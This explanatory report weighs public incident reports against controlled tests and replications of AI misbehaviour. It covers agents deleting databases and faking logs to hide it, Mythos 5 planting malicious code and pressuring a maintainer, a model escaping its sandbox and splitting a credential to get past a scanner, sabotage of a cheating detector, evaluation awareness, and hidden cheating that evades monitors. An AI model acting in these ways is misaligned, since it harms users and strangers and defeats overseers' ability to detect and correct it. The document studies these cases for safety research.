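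The experiment is good evidence that a shared database can lead some agents to cause a disaster during routine work, but it leaves out the most alarming part of the story. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports second-hand that the agent ran a command to delete the database, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide what it had done. An agent in the rebuilt version can lose the records without realising that its tests touch the live site, so its failure is no evidence that the original agent tried to cover anything up. The experiment also can't measure how much the freeze mattered, because both versions include it.

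### How accurate the reports were

ROGUE-AI's agents began with 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation, a security advisory or the victim's account. They confirmed 168 records without changes and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Another 2 records contradicted their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed.

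One of the two contradicted records came from a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Nearly a third of the records therefore needed correcting, but very few were wrong about whether the incident had happened. Errors in the details still matter, because a wrong model name can invalidate a conclusion about a particular company. Some of the errors may have come from the search agents rather than the journalists. A record can also match its source accurately when the source is self-serving. According to Ng and colleagues, reports said that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent try to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment before a 13-hour disruption, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Checking the record against Amazon's statement would confirm what Amazon said, but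 not what caused the disruption.

### What the 89 per cent means

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were suitable for replication. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent's own decision had not caused the harm, and those that would have required training a model to replicate. They sorted the rest into 38 classes by setting and cause, and built 108 replications covering all the classes. They tested five current models on each replication, usually three times per condition.

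Depending on the model, 18 to 33 per cent of the incident sessions ended in harm, compared with at most 1 per cent of the control sessions. For GPT-5.6-luna, harm occurred in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it. The difference shows that the hazards caused nearly all of the harm. The rates don't measure how often harm occurs in everyday use, because the researchers had placed a hazard on the ordinary route through every task.

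Wang and colleagues report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of its replications, but the rate for today's agents was lower. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53 per cent. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, caused the harm in 23 of the other 51 without any change to the build. Another 16 produced the harm after the builders revised them, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a detail of the product, and the remaining 12 never produced it.

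A replication counted as successful if at least one incident session ended in harm. With 15 sessions, a failure that occurs 5 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of appearing at least once, and each round of revision gave it more chances to appear. A patient user can get an alarming screenshot from almost any chatbot for the same reason. The effect matters less here because every change was also made to the control.

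The stricter count is much lower. In 32 replications, the difference between the incident version and the control was too large to attribute to chance, even after correcting for testing so many claims at once. Five of the 32 had no control that differed only in the hazard, and in two a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. The remaining replications, at least 25, provide good evidence that current models do the reported harm and that the suspected cause is responsible.

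A replication can also support only part of a reported incident. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's own security tests broke into Hugging Face after coordinating on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Wang and colleagues could not rebuild the weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure, so they tested only the coordination. They gave 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 separate tasks and withheld a decryption key that half of them needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without the key asked for it there. When the same line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted. This makes it plausible that blocked agents will ask one another for help if they notice a way to do so.

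### Mistakes or misconduct

Wang and colleagues tried to find out why agents took the harmful step in such incidents, which news stories tend to describe as an agent going rogue. They started with replications that each model had repeatedly failed and changed one thing at a time.

They added a note after each of the agent's commands. A neutral note had almost no effect, and the models still caused harm in 83 to 98 per cent of sessions. A note of the same length that named the hazard and its consequence (for example, that the tests would delete the production database) cut the rate to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62 per cent for the other models. Sonnet 4.6, at least, seems to have caused harm mostly because it had not noticed the danger. Repeating the user's rule was much less effective, and the models still caused harm in 67 to 80 per cent of sessions.

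Wang and colleagues went back to the harmful step in individual sessions and let the model choose again with different information. In 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49, the model kept taking the step even when shown a warning at that point. Those cases look more like recklessness than oversight, although the researchers did not test whether the models understood the warning.

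### Who supplies the evidence

The 199 suitable incidents came from people with very different reasons to report them. In 72 cases, an agent harmed somebody in real use. No attacker was involved in 62 of these, and the agent had usually acted on the wrong target or used powers that nobody had limited. Another 89 were demonstrations by researchers on commercial products. Of these, 76 were prompt injections placed in material that the agent reads, such as web pages or emails, compared with only 2 of the 72 real-world cases. The other 38 came from AI companies' own tests and from reports on attackers' campaigns.

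Researchers can demonstrate an injection whenever they like and publish new ones they discover, but they can't easily publish a warning that an agent might one day delete somebody's photographs. Anyone who judged the dangers of agents from researchers' demonstrations would therefore prepare mainly for attackers. Victims of a deletion find out immediately, so relying on their accounts would mean preparing mainly for accidents.

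Wang and colleagues conclude that safety tests should include more ordinary hazards, which seems right. But injections could still be common in practice. Nearly half of the 89 demonstrations disclosed private data, and a victim whose agent sends a copy of a file to a stranger may never know. The replications are better evidence that the danger has declined, since the five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions with published injection attacks on real products. That result may not hold against an attacker who writes a new injection for the specific model being used.

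### What a failed replication means

If an agent causes no harm in n independent sessions, its true failure rate could still be above zero. Wang and colleagues use a standard formula, the Wilson interval, to calculate how high it might plausibly be. With no failures, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is:

upper bound = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

After 15 sessions without a deletion, the upper bound on the deletion rate is about 20 per cent, and after 30 it is about 11 per cent. A model that deletes a database in 1 per cent of sessions would be dangerous in a product with millions of users, yet it would complete 15 sessions without a deletion 86 per cent of the time.

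The upper bound is higher for a single model, because the 15 sessions usually consist of 3 from each of five models, and 3 clean sessions put one model's bound at 56 per cent. The 60 further Replit sessions with GPT-5.6-luna lowered its bound to about 6 per cent.

All these bounds apply to the rebuilt situation, which may differ from the original in important ways. Few reports include the agent's system prompt, its earlier conversation or the exact version of the model, and Wang and colleagues had no company logs to recover them from. They filled the gaps with neutral guesses and ran current models in place of the originals. Of the 51 replications that failed in the main runs, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out. In several attacks, for example, the product's interface automatically loaded an image from the agent's reply, which sent private data to the attacker. A replication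 without that feature would fail even if the report was accurate.

Missing context probably explains most of the 12 permanent failures as well. Seven involved destructive commands or cloud services, and the reports described the command but little of what led up to it. One of the seven was a version of the Kiro incident. Its failure doesn't help us decide between Amazon's account and the journalists', because the builders had to guess what the engineers and the agent had said to each other beforehand.

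Different builders can also get different results from the same report. As a check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm at similar rates in both sets, in 11 of 30 sessions with the new builds and 11 of 33 with the old ones. However, the two sets agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases, little better than a coin toss. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, since each build had only three sessions. The study's overall rates are still more trustworthy than its result for any one incident.

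For the 23 incidents that only older or weaker models repeated, Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes. That conclusion is somewhat too strong given only three runs per model. Also, when a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B repeats a mistake, this shows only that the mistake was possible in the rebuilt situation. The model in the original incident may have failed for another reason.

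Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs and details of the system and its tools, and give them to investigators on request. If investigators had these records, a failed replication would be much stronger evidence against a report.

### Did ChatGPT get lazier in winter?

Missing context was less of an obstacle to reproducing a problem reported in late 2023, when ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy, leaving code unfinished or telling them to do the rest themselves. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints that December and said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users then suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December and was responding to the date in its system prompt.

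Anyone with access to the model could test this by sending the same request with different dates. The developer Rob Lynch asked GPT-4 Turbo for a piece of code 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with one in December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters in May and 4,086 in December, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The researcher Ian Arawjo then repeated the test with about 80 answers for each date and found no significant difference.

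The second test does not refute the first. If the true difference was as large as the one Lynch found, a test with 80 answers per date would have missed it more than 40 per cent of the time. But Lynch's result only weakly supports the theory. His December answers were only 5 per cent shorter, all of them answered the same request, and a shorter program may be just as complete.

Neither test addressed the original complaint, because a model can become lazier for reasons that have nothing to do with the date. In January 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was intended to reduce laziness. The users had probably noticed a real change, but there was never clear evidence that winter had caused it.

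### An incident with the original records

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the records that Wang and colleagues lacked, because the incident happened during one of its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July 2026 that unusual data was leaving its research systems. AISI had asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the internet connected and had turned off some safety filters. Willison quotes AISI's finding that models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

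In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get into the network by planting malicious code in an open-source project run by a stranger. It made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI knows of no resulting harm. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so one possible explanation was that it had mistaken them for part of the simulation.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a session grows too long for a model to read, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers summarised the original transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue. A simulator with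 no internet access supplied the results of the model's commands.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits adding evidence that the maintainer was real. If it had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, that evidence should have stopped it. In separate runs, the researchers asked it directly about the situation instead of letting it continue. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test.

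Then they added a section to the summary saying not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is disturbing, but the instruction stopped most of the attacks, whereas 16 pieces of evidence had stopped none. This suggests that the model could take in new information from the summary, but that learning the maintainer was real did not change its behaviour.

The experiment does not quite establish that Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack knowing it was hurting someone, because asking the model directly prompts it to think about harm, and the original task did not. Across the models in the replay, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that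 the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified were for continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

They also wrote 100 new scenarios with a similar temptation to see whether the behaviour was limited to one session. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and four other models in between 0.3 and 8 per cent, while two models never did. These results are much better evidence of a disposition than the original incident, though only for security challenges in which earlier attempts have failed. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89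 per cent of its runs its reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated.

Even an investigator with complete logs can miss incidents in them. In a different set of incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search had missed a group of transcripts, and that a fourth case turned up in them while the company was preparing records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

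## How public evidence compares with controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers choose the prompts and record every result, so they can calculate how often a model fails. They can also change one thing at a time. Readers of viral posts can do neither. But a test covers only what its designers thought to include, while people ask a popular chatbot almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour afterwards. It cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models that had scored well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

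### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester has 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and it threatens nobody. If it makes threats at a rate p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5 per cent once p passes about 0.3 per cent. The general version is the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is:

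upper limit ≈ 3 / n

A clean run of 1,000 representative trials therefore leaves a rate of up to about 0.3 per cent possible, or 3 million failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. (The Wilson interval that Wang and colleagues used gives a slightly higher limit, because it allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side instead of 5 per cent on one.)

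*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to real benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57 per cent. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts, compared with 299 for a model that fails on one in 100. Benchmarks of the usual size can therefore rule out common failures but not rare ones.

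The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts written from one template. If each family has 25 prompts and the results within it are slightly correlated (0.1, where 1 means identical), 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The limit then rises to roughly 2 per cent.

The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is partly deliberate, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking the chatbot. But even if a chatbot refuses a thousand requests to explain bomb-making, that result can't be used to set an upper limit on how often it flatters people.

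No number of clean tests can disprove one verified failure. But a single failure is weak evidence of the failure rate, even when the number of prompts tested is known. For example, one failure in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent, because the higher rate would produce about five failures.

Small differences in test results also matter more as use grows. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in expected failures. How models compare depends on what counts as a failure, for example whether gibberish counts as well as harmful answers.

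### Causes and consequences

Testers can present the same simulated users to every chatbot. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes simulated mental health conversations that cover combinations of vulnerability, intention and chatbot, with three runs of each. If one chatbot does worse in such a test, the reason can't be that its users are more fragile or complain more readily, but either could explain a difference in public reports.

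Someone still has to decide which replies are worrying. Two AI judges' ratings of whole conversations had a correlation of 0.91, but when 27 clinicians rated individual replies, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with the AI judge's. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so the lower correlation doesn't make the judge useless. But a failure rate can be precise even when raters disagree considerably about what counts as a failure.

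Tests like this measure what a chatbot writes, not what happens to the person who reads it, so public evidence is essential for studying those effects. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that The New York Times found almost 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. No ethical experiment could have produced this evidence, but the cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, or how common such crises are.

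After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of its 800 million users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate supplies the missing rate but doesn't show whether chatbot use caused the symptoms, since some people in any group that large will have them whether or not they use a chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

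The best-documented case of users catching a problem that tests had missed is the update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, excessively flattering. OpenAI published two accounts of it, and the Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a wider investigation.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model to see whether anything seemed wrong, which the company calls a "vibe check". It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

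OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, four employees said that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI decided that their impressions did not outweigh the evaluation and A/B test results. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement.

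OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss the sycophancy. Outsiders can't settle this without the messages, but OpenAI's version reflects better on the company.

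OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users immediately began complaining that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

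OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account of 2 May, which explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also admitted that it had overruled its testers.

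The A/B test had ordinary users, a comparison group and a known denominator, much of which public evidence lacks. It failed because it measured whether people liked the answers. Training had already pushed the model too far towards answers that people like, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

The people who posted on X instead compared a reply with what a sensible person would have said, and found it absurd. The cereal question was a small test with a known right answer. Such posts don't show how many users disliked the update, and the A/B results suggest that many enjoyed it. But OpenAI could conclude that its model was praising bad ideas without a majority of users objecting.

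A controlled test might also have found the fault. The Times reports that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concludes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI hadn't run the right tests. The failure was in the choice of tests, as it was with Sydney, which Microsoft claimed nobody could have discovered in the lab.

Users also noticed the sudden change much better than the gradual one before it. Since March, Altman had been getting emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. That version drew no comparable outcry when it came out, although it had a milder form of the same fault and hundreds of millions of people were using it.

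### Other faults that users noticed first

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic always receives some complaints like these, and at first it couldn't distinguish the new ones from the usual variation. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traces the problem to three bugs in the software that runs the models.

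The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two bugs appeared in late August and disrupted how the software picked each token, so the answer to an English question could have Thai characters in the middle.

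A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Some people therefore got poor responses for hours while others saw nothing unusual, and both groups reported accurately. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

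The users were right that something had changed, but no one could identify the cause from their complaints. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Three overlapping bugs had produced different symptoms on different platforms, and only engineers with access to the servers could separate them.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but a similar failure occurred the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product in March and April 2026. Neither the evaluations nor the company's own use of the product reproduced the resulting complaints at first. One change introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested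 the public version.

Another change was an instruction to keep answers short, which passed several weeks of internal testing. User complaints then prompted Anthropic to run a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one of these showed that the instruction reduced performance by 3 per cent.

OpenAI had a more alarming experience with a model that it had not released to the public, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The model can work on one problem for a very long time, and in limited internal use it behaved in ways that the company's evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they work in, but this one kept looking for a way out.

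In one case, staff asked the model to improve a method of training small language models and to post the results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark said to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled it later. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

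Insiders with full records caught these failures, so this is evidence from use but not public evidence. The GitHub submission, however, was public. Other participants saw it before OpenAI closed it, and several record-breaking entries built on its method. It was a trace of a model escaping its sandbox, but those participants could hardly have recognised it as one.

### Faults that tests found first

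Tests are most useful for harms that nobody is in a position to notice or that haven't happened yet. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

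A study can also correct a suspicion based on anecdotes. When OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a flirtatious new voice for ChatGPT in 2024, some of them told it "I'll miss you" at the end. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. Voice made no difference to their mental and social outcomes, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use did the damage, because lonely people may use it more, but no collection of posts could have revealed the pattern.

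Other experiments concern behaviour that a user would never see. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, cites an Anthropic experiment in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. When researchers asked one of them to write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 per cent of trials. Standard safety training then made the models behave well in tests that resembled chats, but they still misbehaved in tasks where they acted as agents, so a user who had only chatted with such a model would have had nothing to report.

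### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI has tried to combine the realism of public use with the counts that a controlled test provides. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay real conversations through a model that the company hasn't released yet.

The researchers first draw a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. For each message, they delete everything that came after it in the conversation and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if a user asked the old model to check a train time, the new model gets the same request, with the same earlier messages, and writes its own answer.

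An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers write fixed grading instructions for each known kind, and another model uses them to measure the failure rate, which becomes the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare that rate with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, it forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. It included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business customers, programmers using the API, and chats with attached files.

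### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused trouble. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

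Three of the older test's six misses involved extremist content. It had recorded no failures in this category for any model, so it predicted no change, although the real rate had risen from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies in one release. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so the simulation's advantage came entirely from the large changes.

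Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knew last month's rates could probably get a high correlation too. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 15, or about 7.

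One of the best forecasts was for lying about tools. The previous model's rate was 65 per 100,000, the simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

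To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference from the real rates then had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for OpenAI, because a company can improve its simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

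The most disappointing comparison was with a forecast that every rate would stay the same. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall (p = 0.66, where below 0.05 would have counted as a success). Without calculator hacking, the two forecasts would have been almost equally accurate. Eleven kinds had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for 8 of them.

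Those large changes matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, so a developer can't trust the simulation only in those cases. OpenAI's summary for general readers reports the success on large changes but leaves out the overall result, which is in the full paper.

The researchers registered one set of forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4 in March and a revised set in April, after improving the simulator. The paper discloses that the model was already in use by April, although the researchers had not yet looked at the results. It also discloses that they later corrected two mistakes in the registered comparisons, and that both corrections made their method look worse.

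Simulations still cannot reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million, but it would occur about 100 times a week in a product with a billion weekly conversations. If the failure is dramatic enough for people to report, the public is likely to see it before testers do.

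### Whether the model knows it is a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can make a test misleading even with a large sample and perfect scoring. In the AISI study, for instance, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often included a statement that its results were fabricated.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The copies labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones, and between 98.9 and 100 per cent of those from traditional evaluations. The traditional evaluations often had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations mistaken for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

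A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. They found such statements in 26.8 per cent of runs in a set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 0.007 per cent of simulated ones. The simulated conversations therefore seem to have largely avoided the problem, at least for ordinary chats.

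Agents are harder to simulate convincingly, because the simulated files, websites and programs they use must respond as real ones would. The researchers used another model to imitate these responses in 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the model had only limited information, a judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6 per cent of cases. Giving the model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past responses and read-only access to live services raised this to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

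Reports from real use have a clear advantage over controlled tests because the model is usually right to treat the situation as real. This advantage is much weaker when the report comes from a hobbyist who opened with a riddle about blackmail than when it comes from a user whose files were deleted.

### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Only OpenAI can replay OpenAI's recent conversations. To see how well outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to ChatGPT, and the users agreed to have their anonymised chats published.

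The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The researchers also used the results to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive behaviour and similar faults from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though that difference could be due to chance.

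An error of this size is tolerable when deciding what to investigate. For example, an outside group could replay the same public conversations through several companies' models and find that one invents search results ten times as often as the rest. That would be far better evidence than a count of complaints. The same method would be much less useful for choosing between two models whose rates differ by half.

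Results may well be worse elsewhere. WildChat came from users of older versions of ChatGPT, and nobody has checked how well it predicts the behaviour of other companies' products. It contains only chats, so it can't represent how people use agents. Outsiders would also be testing a model through its API, which may differ from the product people use, as Grok's changing scores showed. Only a company with private logs can check whether the forecasts came true.

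### What developers find in their logs

Developers can also search real conversations directly. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then look for something ChatGPT had done that might explain the change. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

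Users had complained in the chat about some of the faults. ChatGPT promised one person that it would work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and kept inventing progress reports for hours. When another person made an ambiguous request, it wrote a short spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all their data. In other conversations, the judges identified faults that the users did not seem to have noticed.

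The patterns also matched what people had been writing on social media. The judges found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more problems with its conversational tone, which many users had described as a loss of warmth. People who post may be unusual, but on this point they had noticed a real difference between the models, which is some reassurance about public complaints.

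The method can miss faults that don't upset users, because it starts from conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Flattery tends to improve mood, so the fault in the April 2025 update might have been among the hardest to find this way. The judges may also be more likely to find fault when a user is visibly upset, which would exaggerate the twofold difference. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether violations rose from 1 to 2 per cent or from 20 to 40 per cent.

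OpenAI decides who may search these logs, what they look for and which results to publish. The Times reports that in early 2025 the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological crises. Outsiders brought many of the cases to light, even though OpenAI had far better records than the newspaper.

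### Silence after a fix

When complaints stop after a company announces a fix, the fault may be gone or just harder to see. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, argues that some fixes encourage faults that are harder to see. If developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor detects cheating, the penalty also favours any form of cheating that the monitor misses, much as antibiotics can favour resistant bacteria.

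Suppose that cheating on a task earns a reward of 1 and costs 0.05 in effort, and that hiding it costs another 0.05. The monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 40 per cent of hidden cheating, and the model gets no reward when it is caught. The average payoffs are then:

open cheating = 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05
hidden cheating = 1 − 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50

If the model can't solve the task honestly, giving up earns no reward, so training will favour hidden cheating. If it cheats on 10 per cent of all tasks both before and after the fix, the share that the monitor flags falls from 9 per cent to 4, and cheating appears to the developer to have more than halved. Training would stop favouring hidden cheating on such tasks only if the monitor caught more than 90 per cent of it.

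Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor with a second one that was not used in training. If the second monitor catches 80 per cent of hidden cheating in this example, it will flag 8 per cent of tasks while the first flags 4 per cent. If the cheating had stopped, both would flag none. The comparison fails if the model has learned to evade both monitors, or if the second raises more false alarms than the first.

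Nobody has tested these equations on the training of a real language model. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs from experiments in which other researchers penalised models for signs of deception. Of the 67 runs that looked clean on two versions of the deception score, 33 had still produced programs that did noticeably worse once hidden tests were included, so a low score was poor evidence that a particular model had improved. But heavier penalties went with less of this behaviour overall. Very large drops in performance became rarer as the penalty grew, from 21 of 29 runs without a penalty to 13 of 90 with the heaviest.

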